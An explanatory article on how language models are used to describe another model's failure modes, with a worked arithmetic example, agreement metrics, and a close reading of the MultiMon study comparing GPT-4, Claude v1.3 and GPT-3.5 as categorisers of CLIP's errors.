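# Language models that name other models' failures, and how the choice of model changes the result

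## How a language model is used to list another model's failures

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Developers mostly test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, and report the share a model gets right. Increasingly, they also give the wrong answers from the model being studied, called the target model, to a second language model and ask it to describe the patterns. The second model then lists the target's weaknesses in plain words, such as "confuses units" or "ignores negation". The list can help developers choose what to fix and users decide when to distrust the target.

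An accuracy score doesn't show why a model failed. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, point out that a wrong answer on a reasoning benchmark may come from weak reasoning, but may equally come from a calculation slip, a badly formatted reply or a mistake in the benchmark itself. A model can also lose points without giving an answer. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, separate whether a response could be graded from whether its answer was right, two questions that a single score merges. A model that reaches its length limit before answering needs a different fix from one that answers wrongly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which offers a checklist for benchmark designers, recommends that they analyse common failures and look for any that are unrelated to the skill being tested.

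People can do this reading themselves, and for a long time they did, but it takes a lot of time. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier team that spent 328 person-hours sorting 687 pieces of faulty computer-written code into two sets of categories. The two automated methods that Nakashima and colleagues ran on the same material took about five and a half minutes and a little over two hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because the automated times cover only writing the categories, not assigning each error to one.

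A failure instance is one concrete case in which the target gives a bad output. A failure mode is a pattern, described in words, that covers many instances. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) requires each mode to have a name, a description and a statement of what evidence would show it. A taxonomy is a set of defined failure modes, sometimes arranged in several levels. For example, the ErrorAtlas taxonomy has 17 top-level categories.

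Suppose a target model answers arithmetic questions on a school website, and a teacher has collected six of its wrong answers.

| Name | Question | Right answer | Target's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens | Anna buys 12 pens at 3 euros each and returns 2. What has she paid in the end? | 30 | 36 |
| Seats | A hall has 18 rows of 24 seats, and 30 seats are broken. How many can people use? | 402 | 432 |
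| Rope | Ben cuts 2 metres of rope into 4 equal pieces. How many centimetres long is each? | 50 | 0.5 |
| Product | What is 47 × 86? | 4,042 | 4,032 |
| Miles | How many kilometres are 5 miles, to one decimal place? | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| Train | A train leaves at 23:30 and travels for 95 minutes. When does it arrive? | 01:05 | 25:05 |

### Four jobs for a language model

A proposer suggests likely failures without being shown any. Told only that the target answers school arithmetic questions, it might suggest negative numbers, long division and units as weak spots, and write test questions for each. Units would be a good guess here. None of the six failures involves negative numbers, which may mean that the target handles them well or that no pupil asked about them. These proposals draw on what the proposer already knows about models in general, so they also serve as a control. Tong, Jones and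 Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, asked language models for failure modes with and without collected failures in the prompt, to find out how much of the list came from the evidence.

A categoriser reads the failure instances and writes the failure modes that group them. Given the teacher's six instances, it might write two modes: "leaves out something the question states" and "works the sum wrongly".

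A labeller assigns individual failures to existing modes. Given a seventh wrong answer, the labeller decides which of the two descriptions fits. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), for example, the model GPT-5.6-sol applies 17 error codes to records of failed runs, and two people label the same records for comparison. Labelling does not change the list of modes, but it determines every percentage computed from the list. A claim that half of a target's failures are omissions therefore depends on the labeller's decisions as well as on the target.

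A checker grades the work of the other three. It might compare the categoriser's two modes with a list the teacher wrote by hand and rate the match from 1 to 5. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses o3-mini for the same purpose, with the same scale. A checker that shares the target's faults may miss them, which is one form of the circularity problem.

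Real systems combine these jobs in different ways. In the method of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, a model first writes a short label for the first major error in each wrong answer. It then builds categories from the labels and, in a separate step, assigns each label to a category. Cemri and colleagues mix proposing with categorising. For some of their codes, a model suggests candidates based on general expectations about the kind of system being studied, and the candidates are kept only if the recorded runs contain evidence for them.

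### Two groupings of the same six answers

The categoriser's two modes differ in where the answer goes wrong. In Pens, Seats and Rope, the target leaves out something the question states, namely the return, the broken seats and the request for centimetres. In Product, Miles and Train, it takes account of the whole question but gets the calculation wrong.

An engineer who wants to repair the target could group the failures by remedy instead. A conversion tool for units and clock times would fix Miles, Train and Rope. An instruction to list every condition before calculating would probably fix Pens and Seats. Product needs a calculator. This grouping gives three failure modes, one with a single instance so far, and places Rope with different failures than the earlier grouping did.

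Both groupings are defensible. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) allows several rules for deciding when a failure counts as new. One compares the failure with a fixed taxonomy. Another, the engineer's rule, checks whether the fixes already in place would have prevented it. A third compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that a computer can measure how similar they are. The right rule depends on what the developer wants the list of failures for.

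Grouping by topic alone is harder to defend, because putting Miles and Train together under "travel" tells a developer little about what went wrong. *ProbeLLM* (2026) requires groups to reflect how a model fails as well as what the question is about, so it builds each embedding from the question and a description of the error. *ProbeAgent* (2026) gives the reason: different tasks can expose the same error, and similar bad outcomes can have different causes. Its method also lets one failure match several descriptions or none. Rope, for example, would match both "leaves out something the question states" and "mishandles units".

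### Instances, categories and causes

*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that discussions of model errors tend to conflate. Failure events are the concrete errors. Taxonomy categories are the labels somebody chose for grouping those errors, and they depend on how finely that person divided them. Latent failure modes are the underlying clusters that the categories are meant to approximate. Interventions are the repairs, and one repair often addresses several categories.

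The six answers show how much categories can differ from causes. In Pens, Seats, Rope and Train, the target performs one correct operation and then stops. It multiplies but does not subtract, divides but does not convert, or adds but does not carry the time past midnight. Perhaps a single tendency to stop after the first step produced all four errors. Neither grouping has a category for that tendency, and each puts the four answers in more than one category. Rereading the original six answers would not settle whether the tendency exists, but a teacher could test for it with new questions, some that need one step and some that need two.

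Arbuzov and colleagues accept that nobody can measure latent modes directly, and that nobody has measured how far published categories are from them. Cemri and colleagues go further and reject the idea that there is a hidden true taxonomy to recover. They describe their categories as generalisations from a sample, which may or may not be useful. On either view, an evaluator has no true list to compare against and has to judge a list indirectly. Four ways of doing this are in common use.

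### Four ways to judge a list

The simplest way to measure a list of failures is to count the modes in it. Tong and colleagues use this count as their measure of quantity, on the reasonable assumption that a method that finds more kinds of failure has covered more of the target model's failures. But a categoriser can lengthen its list by splitting one mode into several, and whoever writes the prompt can often set the length. Nakashima and colleagues, for example, tell their categorisers how many levels and categories to produce.

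Very broad failure modes also make a count misleading. "Makes mistakes in arithmetic" covers all six failures but is too general to be useful. Stringham and colleagues detect such cases by calculating two figures for each group of questions. Coverage is the share of all the target's errors that fall in the group, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. If the six errors came from 100 arithmetic questions, "arithmetic" has a coverage of 1 but an error ratio of only 6/94, or 0.06. "Units and clock times" covers three of the six errors. If the target answered six other questions of that kind correctly, the group's error ratio is 3/6, or 0.5, which is high enough to justify warning pupils.

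A count also leaves out modes that have yet to appear. The Good–Turing estimator of 1953 estimates the chance that the next observation is of a new kind as the share of observations whose kind has occurred exactly once. For the six failures under the first grouping, the estimate is zero, since both modes have three instances. Under the engineer's grouping, Product is the only failure in its mode, so the estimate is one in six. Six cases are far too few for a serious estimate, but the result would depend on the grouping even with more data. Li and colleagues build a stronger version, an upper bound that a developer can check after every test to decide when to stop testing, and they state that its usefulness still depends on how a new failure is defined.

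A more demanding test is whether a description leads to new failures. In Tong and colleagues' procedure, a language model reads the description of a failure mode and writes new inputs that should trigger it. The success rate is the percentage that do. If a model writes ten new questions from "mishandles units and clock times" and the target fails on seven, the success rate is 70%. That figure means little unless the target does better on ordinary questions of similar difficulty. It also depends on how well the first model writes questions. A description can score well even if it misidentifies the cause of the failures. For example, many unit questions need two steps, so a target that always stops after one would fail them even if it handled units correctly. *ProbeAgent* avoids writing new questions by setting aside some failures before the grouping starts and testing the descriptions on them.

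Where someone has already written a list by hand, or a rival method has produced one, an evaluator can compare the two. Suppose that the teacher's list has four modes, the categoriser's has five, and three of the five match one of the teacher's. Precision is the share of found items that are right, 3/5 or 0.60. Recall is the share of right items that the categoriser found, 3/4 or 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean:

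F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The same calculation works for single labels, and *AlphaDiana* uses it to compare its labeller with each of its two human annotators. Stringham and colleagues measure only recall, in a graded form. Their checker rates every generated pattern against every known one, and they average the best ratings for each known pattern. This score does not penalize superfluous or false patterns, so a long list has an advantage.

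Somebody must also decide what counts as a match. "Forgets to convert" and "leaves out something the question states" both describe Rope, but only a lenient checker would accept them as a match. The hand-written list is also an imperfect standard, because a categoriser that returned the engineer's grouping would lose marks if the list used the teacher's.

The last method asks whether raters, human or machine, assign the same instances to the same category. Raw percentages mislead here, because two raters who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

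κ = (Pr(a) − Pr(e)) / (1 − Pr(e))

Kappa is (Pr(a) − Pr(e)) / (1 − Pr(e)), where Pr(a) is the observed share of agreement and Pr(e) is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. Suppose two raters decide for each of 100 failures whether it "leaves out something the question states". Both say yes to 30 and both say no to 40; the first rater alone says yes to 20 and the second alone to 10. They agree on 70, so Pr(a) is 0.70. The first rater says yes 50% of the time and the second 40%, so Pr(e) is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a usual minimum for strong agreement and notes that the minimum is 0.80 in many texts.

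Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if one answer is much more common than the other. In an invented example, both raters say no to 94 of the 100 failures, and each says yes to three that the other rejects. They agree 94% of the time, yet kappa is slightly below zero. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats such low values as a distortion and also reports an adjusted kappa. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* treats them as a warning that the raters disagree about which cases deserve the rare label. The second interpretation seems more useful for failure modes, because many are rare and raters can agree on most cases without ever agreeing on a yes, as in the example.

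Cemri and colleagues accept a taxonomy only after four model raters apply it consistently, but they say this shows only consistent use, not that the taxonomy is correct. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports agreement between a person and a model separately from agreement between two people, and treats the person-model agreement as auxiliary evidence.

Kappa also requires both raters to use the same categories, which two categorisers working independently will not do. An evaluator can instead compare their groupings with the Rand index, the share of all pairs of failures that both groupings put together or both keep apart. The six answers form 15 pairs, and the two groupings above agree on nine of them, giving an index of 0.60. Correcting for chance lowers this to about 0.12, so two sensible groupings of the same answers can look almost unrelated.

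### What can change a list

The model that writes the list is one of several influences on it. One model may treat Miles and Train as separate failure modes, while another combines them. The prompt can matter as much as the model. An instruction to group failures by the repair they need would push most capable models towards the engineer's version. Tong and colleagues ask for failures specific enough that someone could reliably produce more of them, which discourages entries like "makes mistakes in arithmetic".

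A categoriser can only find failure modes that appear in the sample. If the teacher had missed Product, the engineer's list would have no calculator mode. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, because reading them all would have cost too much. A sample can also contain cases that are not failures of the target, such as questions with a wrong answer key, and a categoriser will try to explain those too.

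The order in which failures are read and the order in which categories are tested can both affect the result. Many categorisers read failures in batches, writing categories from the first batch and revising them as they read later ones, so early failures may shape the list more than late ones. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) examines a labelling procedure that tests its categories in a fixed sequence and stops at the first that fits. Under such a rule, Rope counts as an omission if omissions are tested before unit errors, and as a unit error if the order is reversed.

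Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model with the same prompt can return a different list on a second run. Tong and colleagues query each model three times and pool the results. Nakashima and colleagues repeat the generation five times on their cheapest dataset and report the spread, and *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) compares taxonomies from five random seeds. To attribute a difference between two lists to the choice of model, a researcher has to give both models the same failures, in the same order and with the same prompt, and run each model several times. If two runs of one model differ as much as two models do, the experiment has not shown that the choice of model changes the list.

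## MultiMon: three models categorise the same failures of CLIP

In 2023, Tong and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 the same failures and the same prompt, and compared the lists the models wrote. This appears to be the first direct comparison of categorisers. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores are a poor guide to what a categoriser would find today. The experiment's design is still useful because they also changed the sample of failures, ran the prompt without one, and replaced the model that tests the descriptions.

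### Finding failures without an answer key

The target is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns both into embeddings in one shared space, so a program can check how well a caption fits an image by comparing two lists of numbers. Herzog (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, describes this as the most basic use of CLIP and one that remains ubiquitous. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and depends on the angle between them:

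cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each arrow has length 5, so the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25 and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

Many text-to-image systems of 2023, including Stable Diffusion, used CLIP's text encoder to process the user's text. If the encoder gives "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" almost the same embedding, the rest of the system can barely distinguish them, and at least one of the two images will probably be wrong. Tong and colleagues count each such pair as one failure instance and call it an erroneous agreement, because the two inputs produce the same output when they should not.

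This method doesn't need an answer key. The teacher in the arithmetic example had to know that 47 × 86 is 4,042, whereas this method only requires knowing that two sentences differ in meaning. It is also fast because it doesn't require generating pictures, which took more than a minute each on some of the systems. But it only finds cases where CLIP confuses two sentences with different meanings, so it misses errors where CLIP misrepresents a sentence without confusing it with another in the corpus.

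To check that the sentences in a pair differ in meaning, Tong and colleagues use a second model, DistilRoBERTa, a small text-embedding model, and keep only pairs that it scores below 0.7 for similarity. If DistilRoBERTa misses the same difference that CLIP misses, it also rates the pair as similar, and the pair is discarded before any language model can categorise it. The researchers set the threshold low to keep out duplicates, and they acknowledge that many pairs with different meanings score above it.

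### From 150 pairs to a success rate

MultiMon (short for "multimodal monitor") has three steps. It first searches a corpus for erroneous agreements. Tong and colleagues used two corpora: MS-COCO, a collection of photograph captions, and SNLI, a set of short sentences written for research on logical inference. MS-COCO yielded about 2.1 million qualifying pairs and SNLI about 34,000. MultiMon keeps the 150 pairs from each corpus with the highest CLIP similarity, because prompts at the time could not hold many more. This is 0.007% of the MS-COCO pairs and 0.4% of the SNLI pairs. The categorisers therefore receive only the most extreme cases, which may not be typical of CLIP's errors.

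In the second step, a categoriser reads the 150 pairs and lists the general failures behind them. Tong and colleagues prompt it to list as many failures as possible, to look for differences that matter visually, and to stick to the examples. They query each model three times, in a new session each time.

The third step tests each description. A language model, called the generator, uses the description to write new pairs of sentences that CLIP should confuse if the description is right. In the main comparison, GPT-4 is the generator for all three categorisers. It could write at most 41 pairs in one reply, so the researchers prompted it twice to get 82 pairs per description. The success rate is the share of these pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.88.

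The 0.88 threshold comes from a study of generated images. Tong and colleagues took 100 pairs of sentences from MultiMon and 100 from a control version, and used one of four text-to-image systems, picked at random for each pair, to draw both sentences. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which version a pair came from, then labelled each image as matching the first sentence, the second or neither. A pair counted as a failure if at least one of its images got the wrong label. The share of failures rose with CLIP similarity and jumped to about 65% at 0.88, so roughly a third of the pairs near the threshold caused no visible error.

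The control version gave the categoriser random caption pairs instead of erroneous agreements. The categoriser still returned a list of failure modes, and the sentence pairs generated from that list looked plausible. Only 20.5% of the generated pairs led to a wrong picture, compared with 80% for MultiMon. A convincing list is weak evidence that the categoriser was given real failures, which is a good reason to test its descriptions on new instances.

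The success rate also has a limitation, because it does not measure whether the new sentences differ in meaning. "A nice house" and "a lovely house" would count as a success, although one picture suits both. The labellers judged about 9% of MultiMon's generated prompts to be visually identical. This matters most for a failure mode like near synonyms, where high similarity may be the correct output for the generated sentences.

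CLIP may still encode the difference between two sentences whose similarity is above 0.88. Tong and colleagues note that a later component could in principle use the small difference that remains. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) supports this by showing that a single linear transformation of the text embeddings lowers the similarity between captions and versions of them with permuted words, so the original embeddings must have contained some of the difference. The success rate is best read as the chance that CLIP places two sentences close together, which often but not always leads to a wrong picture.

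### More failure modes, but not better descriptions

GPT-4 found 14 failure modes, Claude 11 and GPT-3.5 8. The table gives the success rate of each description, with GPT-4 as the generator throughout. A dash means the researchers did not credit the model with that mode.

| Failure mode | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| Temporal differences | 96.2% | 98.7% | – |
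| Quantifiers | 98.7% | 43.9% | – |
| Semantic roles (who does what to whom) | 91.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Absence vs presence | 91.5% | 96.1% | – |
| Homonyms | 1.2% | 47.9% | – |
| Subtle differences | 86.6% | 93.9% | 79.5% |
| Spatial relations | 89.6% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| Attribute differences | 35.3% | – | 18.4% |
| Near synonyms | 65.9% | – | 56.1% |
| Numerical differences | 72.0% | – | 68.5% |
| Action states | 41.5% | 59.8% | – |
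| Subject identity (gender, age) | 62.2% | 81.7% | 48.8% |
| Granularity (intensity) | 62.5% | 64.6% | 42.3% |

All three models found five of the modes: negation, subtle differences, spatial relations, subject identity and granularity. The average success rate on those five was 80.2% for GPT-4, 83.3% for Claude and 69.5% for GPT-3.5. If the 82 pairs behind each figure are independent, the gap of about three points between Claude and GPT-4 has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5 trails GPT-4 by about four standard errors, and its descriptions did worse on all eight modes that the two models share.

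GPT-4 found more failure modes than Claude, but Claude's descriptions had the higher success rate on eight of the 11 modes that both models found. If a good description is one with a success rate of at least 75%, each model has seven. GPT-4 found three modes that Claude did not: attribute differences, near synonyms and numerical differences, with an average success rate of 58%. GPT-3.5 also found these three, so a developer who pooled the lists from Claude and GPT-3.5 would have had all 14 modes in the table.

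In the main text, Tong and colleagues write that 12 of GPT-4's 14 descriptions succeed at least half the time. Their appendix shows 11, because homonyms, attribute differences and action states all fall below 50%. They also conclude that better language models tend to improve the failure modes that MultiMon finds. The figures support this when GPT-3.5 is compared with GPT-4 and Claude, but whether GPT-4 does better than Claude depends on whether one counts the failure modes or compares their success rates.

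GPT-4 and Claude differed most on quantifiers and homonyms. On quantifiers, words such as "few" and "many", GPT-4's description succeeded 98.7% of the time and Claude's 43.9%. On homonyms, Claude's did better, at 47.9% to GPT-4's 1.2%. Tong and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of the descriptions, and suggest that one model may describe a failure more fully and faithfully than another. That explanation assumes that both models described the same failure, but the full descriptions in the appendix show that in several cases they described different ones.

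### When two descriptions count as the same failure mode

GPT-4's entry under "Homonyms" is about "words with multiple meanings", while Claude's begins "Failures on metaphorical or abstract language". These are different hypotheses about CLIP, since a homonym such as "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment without any metaphor. The 1.2% and 47.9% in the homonym row are therefore scores for two different failure modes, and can't be used to compare how well the models described homonyms.

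The quantifier row has a similar problem. GPT-4's entry covers words like "few", "some" and "many". Claude's covers these and "singular and plural nouns", which widens the range of pairs requested from the generator. GPT-3.5's entry about "singular and plural instances" is very close to that part of Claude's, but the researchers filed GPT-3.5's under numerical differences and counted Claude's only under quantifiers. If they had applied one rule to both, Claude could have had 12 modes.

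Other matches are loose as well. Under "Absence vs presence", GPT-4 describes objects that are or are not in a scene, while Claude describes "differences in specificity or details". Under "Granularity", GPT-4 writes about "different levels of action intensity" and Claude about "different types of motion or action". Stroking a cat gently and stroking it vigorously differ in intensity but are the same type of action, unlike walking and jumping. In its definition under "Subject identity", GPT-3.5 writes that CLIP might "fail to encode the syntactic structure of a sentence", which has nothing to do with identity, though its example of a man and a woman in white shirts crossing a street does fit the heading.

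Tong and colleagues give no rule for deciding when two entries are the same. Every entry from Claude and GPT-3.5 ended up under one of GPT-4's 14 headings. GPT-4 may have found everything the other two did, but the same pattern would appear if someone had started with GPT-4's list and fitted the other two lists into it. The entry on metaphor suggests that some fitting took place.

GPT-4's list also contains overlaps. Negation and absence vs presence are hard to separate, since "a sky without clouds" fits both. Quantifiers and numerical differences both concern how many objects should appear. Merging these two pairs would reduce GPT-4's list to 12 modes and remove at most one from Claude's, so GPT-4's lead would shrink from three modes to one or two. The counts of 14, 11 and eight depend on how the researchers separated the categories, so small differences between them mean little.

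The researchers also applied MultiMon to T5, a text encoder from Google that some image systems use in place of CLIP. GPT-4, as both categoriser and generator, found eight failure modes of T5, with an average success rate of 77.3%. The researchers count one of these, temporal differences, as unique to T5, although temporal differences is also the second entry in the list for CLIP. The distinction is justified, because the CLIP entry concerns past, present and future and the T5 entry concerns the time of day. But the researchers used a looser standard for treating two failures as the same when they put metaphors under homonyms.

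Some of the mismatches may be clerical. GPT-4's T5 entry on comparative and superlative forms has a description about a car following a truck, identical to the one for spatial relationships in another of the study's lists. Somebody probably pasted it into the wrong place. If similar slips affected the comparison of the three categorisers, the printed wording may not always match what the generator received.

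### The same description with another generator

To see how much the success rate depends on the generator, Tong and colleagues also had Claude and GPT-3.5 write new pairs from the first seven of GPT-4's descriptions. They kept CLIP and the threshold the same.

| GPT-4's description | Pairs by GPT-4 | Pairs by Claude | Pairs by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Temporal differences | 96.2% | 97.0% | 4.2% |
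| Quantifiers | 98.7% | 65.8% | 0.0% |
| Semantic roles | 91.5% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Absence vs presence | 91.5% | 90.2% | 11.4% |
| Homonyms | 1.2% | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| Subtle differences | 86.6% | 100% | 80.3% |

With GPT-3.5 as the generator, the success rate for quantifiers fell from 98.7% to zero. A developer who had only GPT-3.5 would have wrongly concluded that CLIP handles quantifiers well or that the description was useless. GPT-3.5's quantifier pairs had an average similarity of 0.74, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4's, probably because GPT-3.5 changed too much of each sentence. "A bowl with many apples" and "a bowl with few apples" test the description well because they differ in only one word. If the fruit or the container also changes, CLIP may place the sentences apart because of that change rather than the quantifier.

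GPT-4's description of the homonym failure succeeded 1.2% of the time when GPT-4 wrote the pairs and 51.1% when Claude wrote them, which is slightly above the 47.9% for Claude's entry on metaphor. So the very low score came largely from GPT-4's pairs rather than its description. Homonym pairs are harder to write than quantifier pairs because the ambiguous word has to stay while the words around it change enough to alter its meaning.

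Using GPT-4 to generate from every description could have favoured GPT-4's own descriptions, since a model may follow instructions better when they are phrased in its own way. The results show no sign of a large advantage. On the same seven modes, GPT-4 as generator averaged 80.8% with its own descriptions and 82.0% with Claude's. Claude did better than GPT-4 as a generator from GPT-4's descriptions, averaging 86.3%.

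These figures do not rule out a smaller advantage, because Tong and colleagues did not test Claude as the generator for Claude's descriptions:

| | GPT-4 writes the pairs | Claude writes the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's descriptions | 80.8% | 86.3% |
| Claude's descriptions | 82.0% | not measured |

If the missing figure were 95%, switching from GPT-4's descriptions to Claude's would raise Claude's success rate by almost nine points and GPT-4's by about one. That would suggest that each generator does relatively better with its own wording. A figure near 87% would suggest no such effect. The loose matching makes this table harder to interpret too, because three of the seven rows behind it (quantifiers, absence vs presence, and homonyms) compare descriptions that differ in content as well as wording. In a clean test, each model would rewrite the same description in its own words, and each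 generator would work from every version.

Vague descriptions are a likely cause of GPT-3.5's low score as a categoriser. For the granularity failure, GPT-3.5 wrote little more than that CLIP encodes sentences about actions and movements similarly. A generator given this description can write a pair about any two movements, and CLIP may well encode those differently. GPT-3.5's weakness as a generator doesn't explain the score, because GPT-4 wrote the pairs in that comparison.

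Small changes to the generating prompt had effects of a similar size. In one test, GPT-4 wrote pairs from its own 14 descriptions, with a sentence added to the prompt asking for examples related to self-driving cars. The success rate for action states rose from 41.5% to 94.7%, and the rate for near synonyms fell from 65.9% to 17.0%. When the added sentence mentioned the game Pokémon Go instead, the rate for attribute differences rose from 35.3% to 92.0%. The topic evidently has a large effect, perhaps because CLIP encodes a stopping car and a turning car similarly for reasons that do not apply to a barking dog and a sleeping dog.

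These swings may arise partly because GPT-4 writes its pairs in one session and tends to repeat a pattern. For example, all five pairs that the researchers print for absence vs presence contrast something present with the same thing negated by "without" or "no". Eighty-two pairs built on a few patterns carry less information than 82 independent ones, so the standard errors given earlier are probably too small. Several fresh sessions per description would have shown how much the success rate varies when the description stays the same.

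*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) makes controlled edits to captions instead of using a generator. The average similarity between CLIP's internal representations of a caption before and after one edit is 0.943 when a colour changes and 0.992 when a relation changes. This fits the order in the comparison, where spatial relations scored far higher than attribute differences. But 0.943 is well above MultiMon's threshold, so colour changes would count as a frequent failure. GPT-4's description of attribute differences, which covers colour and size, produced failures only 35.3% of the time. The two measurements are not fully comparable, because the later one uses a vector from inside the text encoder. Still, they suggest that MultiMon's figure understates how often CLIP neglects attributes, probably because many of GPT-4's pairs differed in more than one attribute.

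### A list written without failures

A categoriser might list weaknesses described in its training data instead of inferring them from the 150 pairs. Earlier researchers had already described some of the modes, showing that CLIP often ignores word order and that BERT, a 2018 language model, has trouble with negation. Tong and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 the same prompt without the parts that refer to failure instances. It named only two of the 14 modes, homonyms and subtle differences, and their average success rate was 29.3%.

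The low count is good evidence that the collected pairs shaped the list. Negation, quantifiers and temporal differences all had success rates above 95% in the full run, but GPT-4 suggested none of them when it was given no examples. The test covered only GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether Claude or GPT-3.5 relied on the pairs as much.

The 29.3% success rate without failure instances in the prompt is weaker evidence than it looks. It is the average of 4.9% for homonyms and 53.7% for subtle differences. With the instances in the prompt, the same two modes scored 1.2% and 86.6%, an average of 43.9%. The fair comparison is between these two averages, since the other 12 modes have no counterpart in the run without instances. The whole improvement comes from subtle differences. Homonyms scored slightly lower with the instances, by about three pairs in 82.

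GPT-4 may well have included homonyms in its main list from general knowledge too. It proposes them whether or not it has seen any failures, and they have the lowest success rate of its 14 modes. Ambiguous words are a well-known difficulty for language software, so a model asked for an embedding model's weaknesses is likely to mention them. Developers can run the same test and check more carefully any entry that also appears when the model is shown no failures.

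This result comes from a 2023 model. Newer models were probably trained on text about CLIP's problems with negation, counting and word order, partly because of this study, and might name many of the 14 modes without being shown any instances. A repeat of the main comparison would therefore need a control run without instances for every categoriser. Automated Capability Discovery, a later system, normally makes proposals without collected failures.

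### Changing the sample

The two corpora produced different lists of failures, with temporal differences emerging only from MS-COCO and numerical differences only from SNLI. Both are important failures of CLIP by the success rate, which for GPT-4's descriptions was 96.2% for temporal differences and 72.0% for numerical differences. A developer who used only one corpus would have missed one of them, however good the categoriser was.

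Tong and colleagues also filtered the sample by topic. They used GPT-3.5 to pick out pairs whose difference would matter to a self-driving car, and gave these to GPT-4. It returned five failure modes, four of them with success rates above 95%. The categories resembled earlier ones, but the descriptions were different. Attribute differences, for example, now referred to the distinction between a pedestrian and a cyclist crossing the street. That description had a success rate of only 41%.

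GPT-4 listed 14 failure modes from general pairs for CLIP, five from filtered pairs for CLIP and eight from pairs for T5. These counts vary more than those of the three categorisers on the general pairs. The researchers may not have queried GPT-4 equally often in each case, and a filtered sample should yield fewer modes. Even so, the sample affected the length of the list at least as much as the choice among these three models did.

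### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer categorisers. Doing so would take little work, because the code page for *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Models with Language Models* contains both prompts, and Tong, Jones and Steinhardt tell users to copy the collected pairs into GPT-4 or Claude by hand. Current models accept far longer prompts, so they could read thousands of pairs instead of the 150 that the 2023 models read. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did rebuild their ErrorAtlas taxonomy with a second model, but it covers the errors of language models.

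*Unveiling Glitches* (Ranjan, Wen and Bhat, 2024) applied the method with a single categoriser, GPT-3.5, to study how CLIP encodes images. The researchers looked for images on which CLIP and DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, disagree about which other images are most similar. They gave the captions to GPT-3.5 with a prompt taken almost word for word from MultiMon. They report 14 faults, including confusing action with stillness and perceiving water where there is none. GPT-3.5 found only eight modes for Tong and colleagues, but the list of 14 also includes what Ranjan and colleagues found by inspecting many transformed images themselves, so the higher count doesn't show that GPT-3.5 had improved.

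*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) extends erroneous agreement to images more systematically. It collected pairs of images with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 and a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6. People then wrote 300 simple questions about the visible differences, such as which way a dog is facing. GPT-4, the only model used to categorise the failures, read the questions and answer options without the images and grouped them into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Because GPT-4 worked from human descriptions of the failures, its list could not include a difference that the question writers overlooked.

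The nine patterns became the categories of a benchmark with 15 image pairs for each. Larger and better-trained versions of CLIP improved on two patterns, "colour and appearance" and "state and condition", but still struggled with the other seven. *un²CLIP* (2025) still reports its results separately for each of the nine. One run of categorising by GPT-4 has thus determined how later researchers break down CLIP's weaknesses. Another categoriser might have merged "positional and relational context" with "orientation and direction", which would have changed the result of seven out of nine. Because every pattern has the same number of pairs, the benchmark also doesn't show how common each one was in the original sample.

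*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024), the nearest later comparison of categorisers, studies a different kind of target, image classifiers, which assign each picture to a class such as "waterbird" or "landbird". The method computes the average difference between the embeddings of correctly and wrongly classified images, then retrieves the 200 sentences closest to that difference for ordinary photographs, or the closest 100 for medical images. A language model reads these sentences and suggests what the classifier may be relying on. The method tests each suggestion by checking whether the classifier does worse on images that lack the feature.

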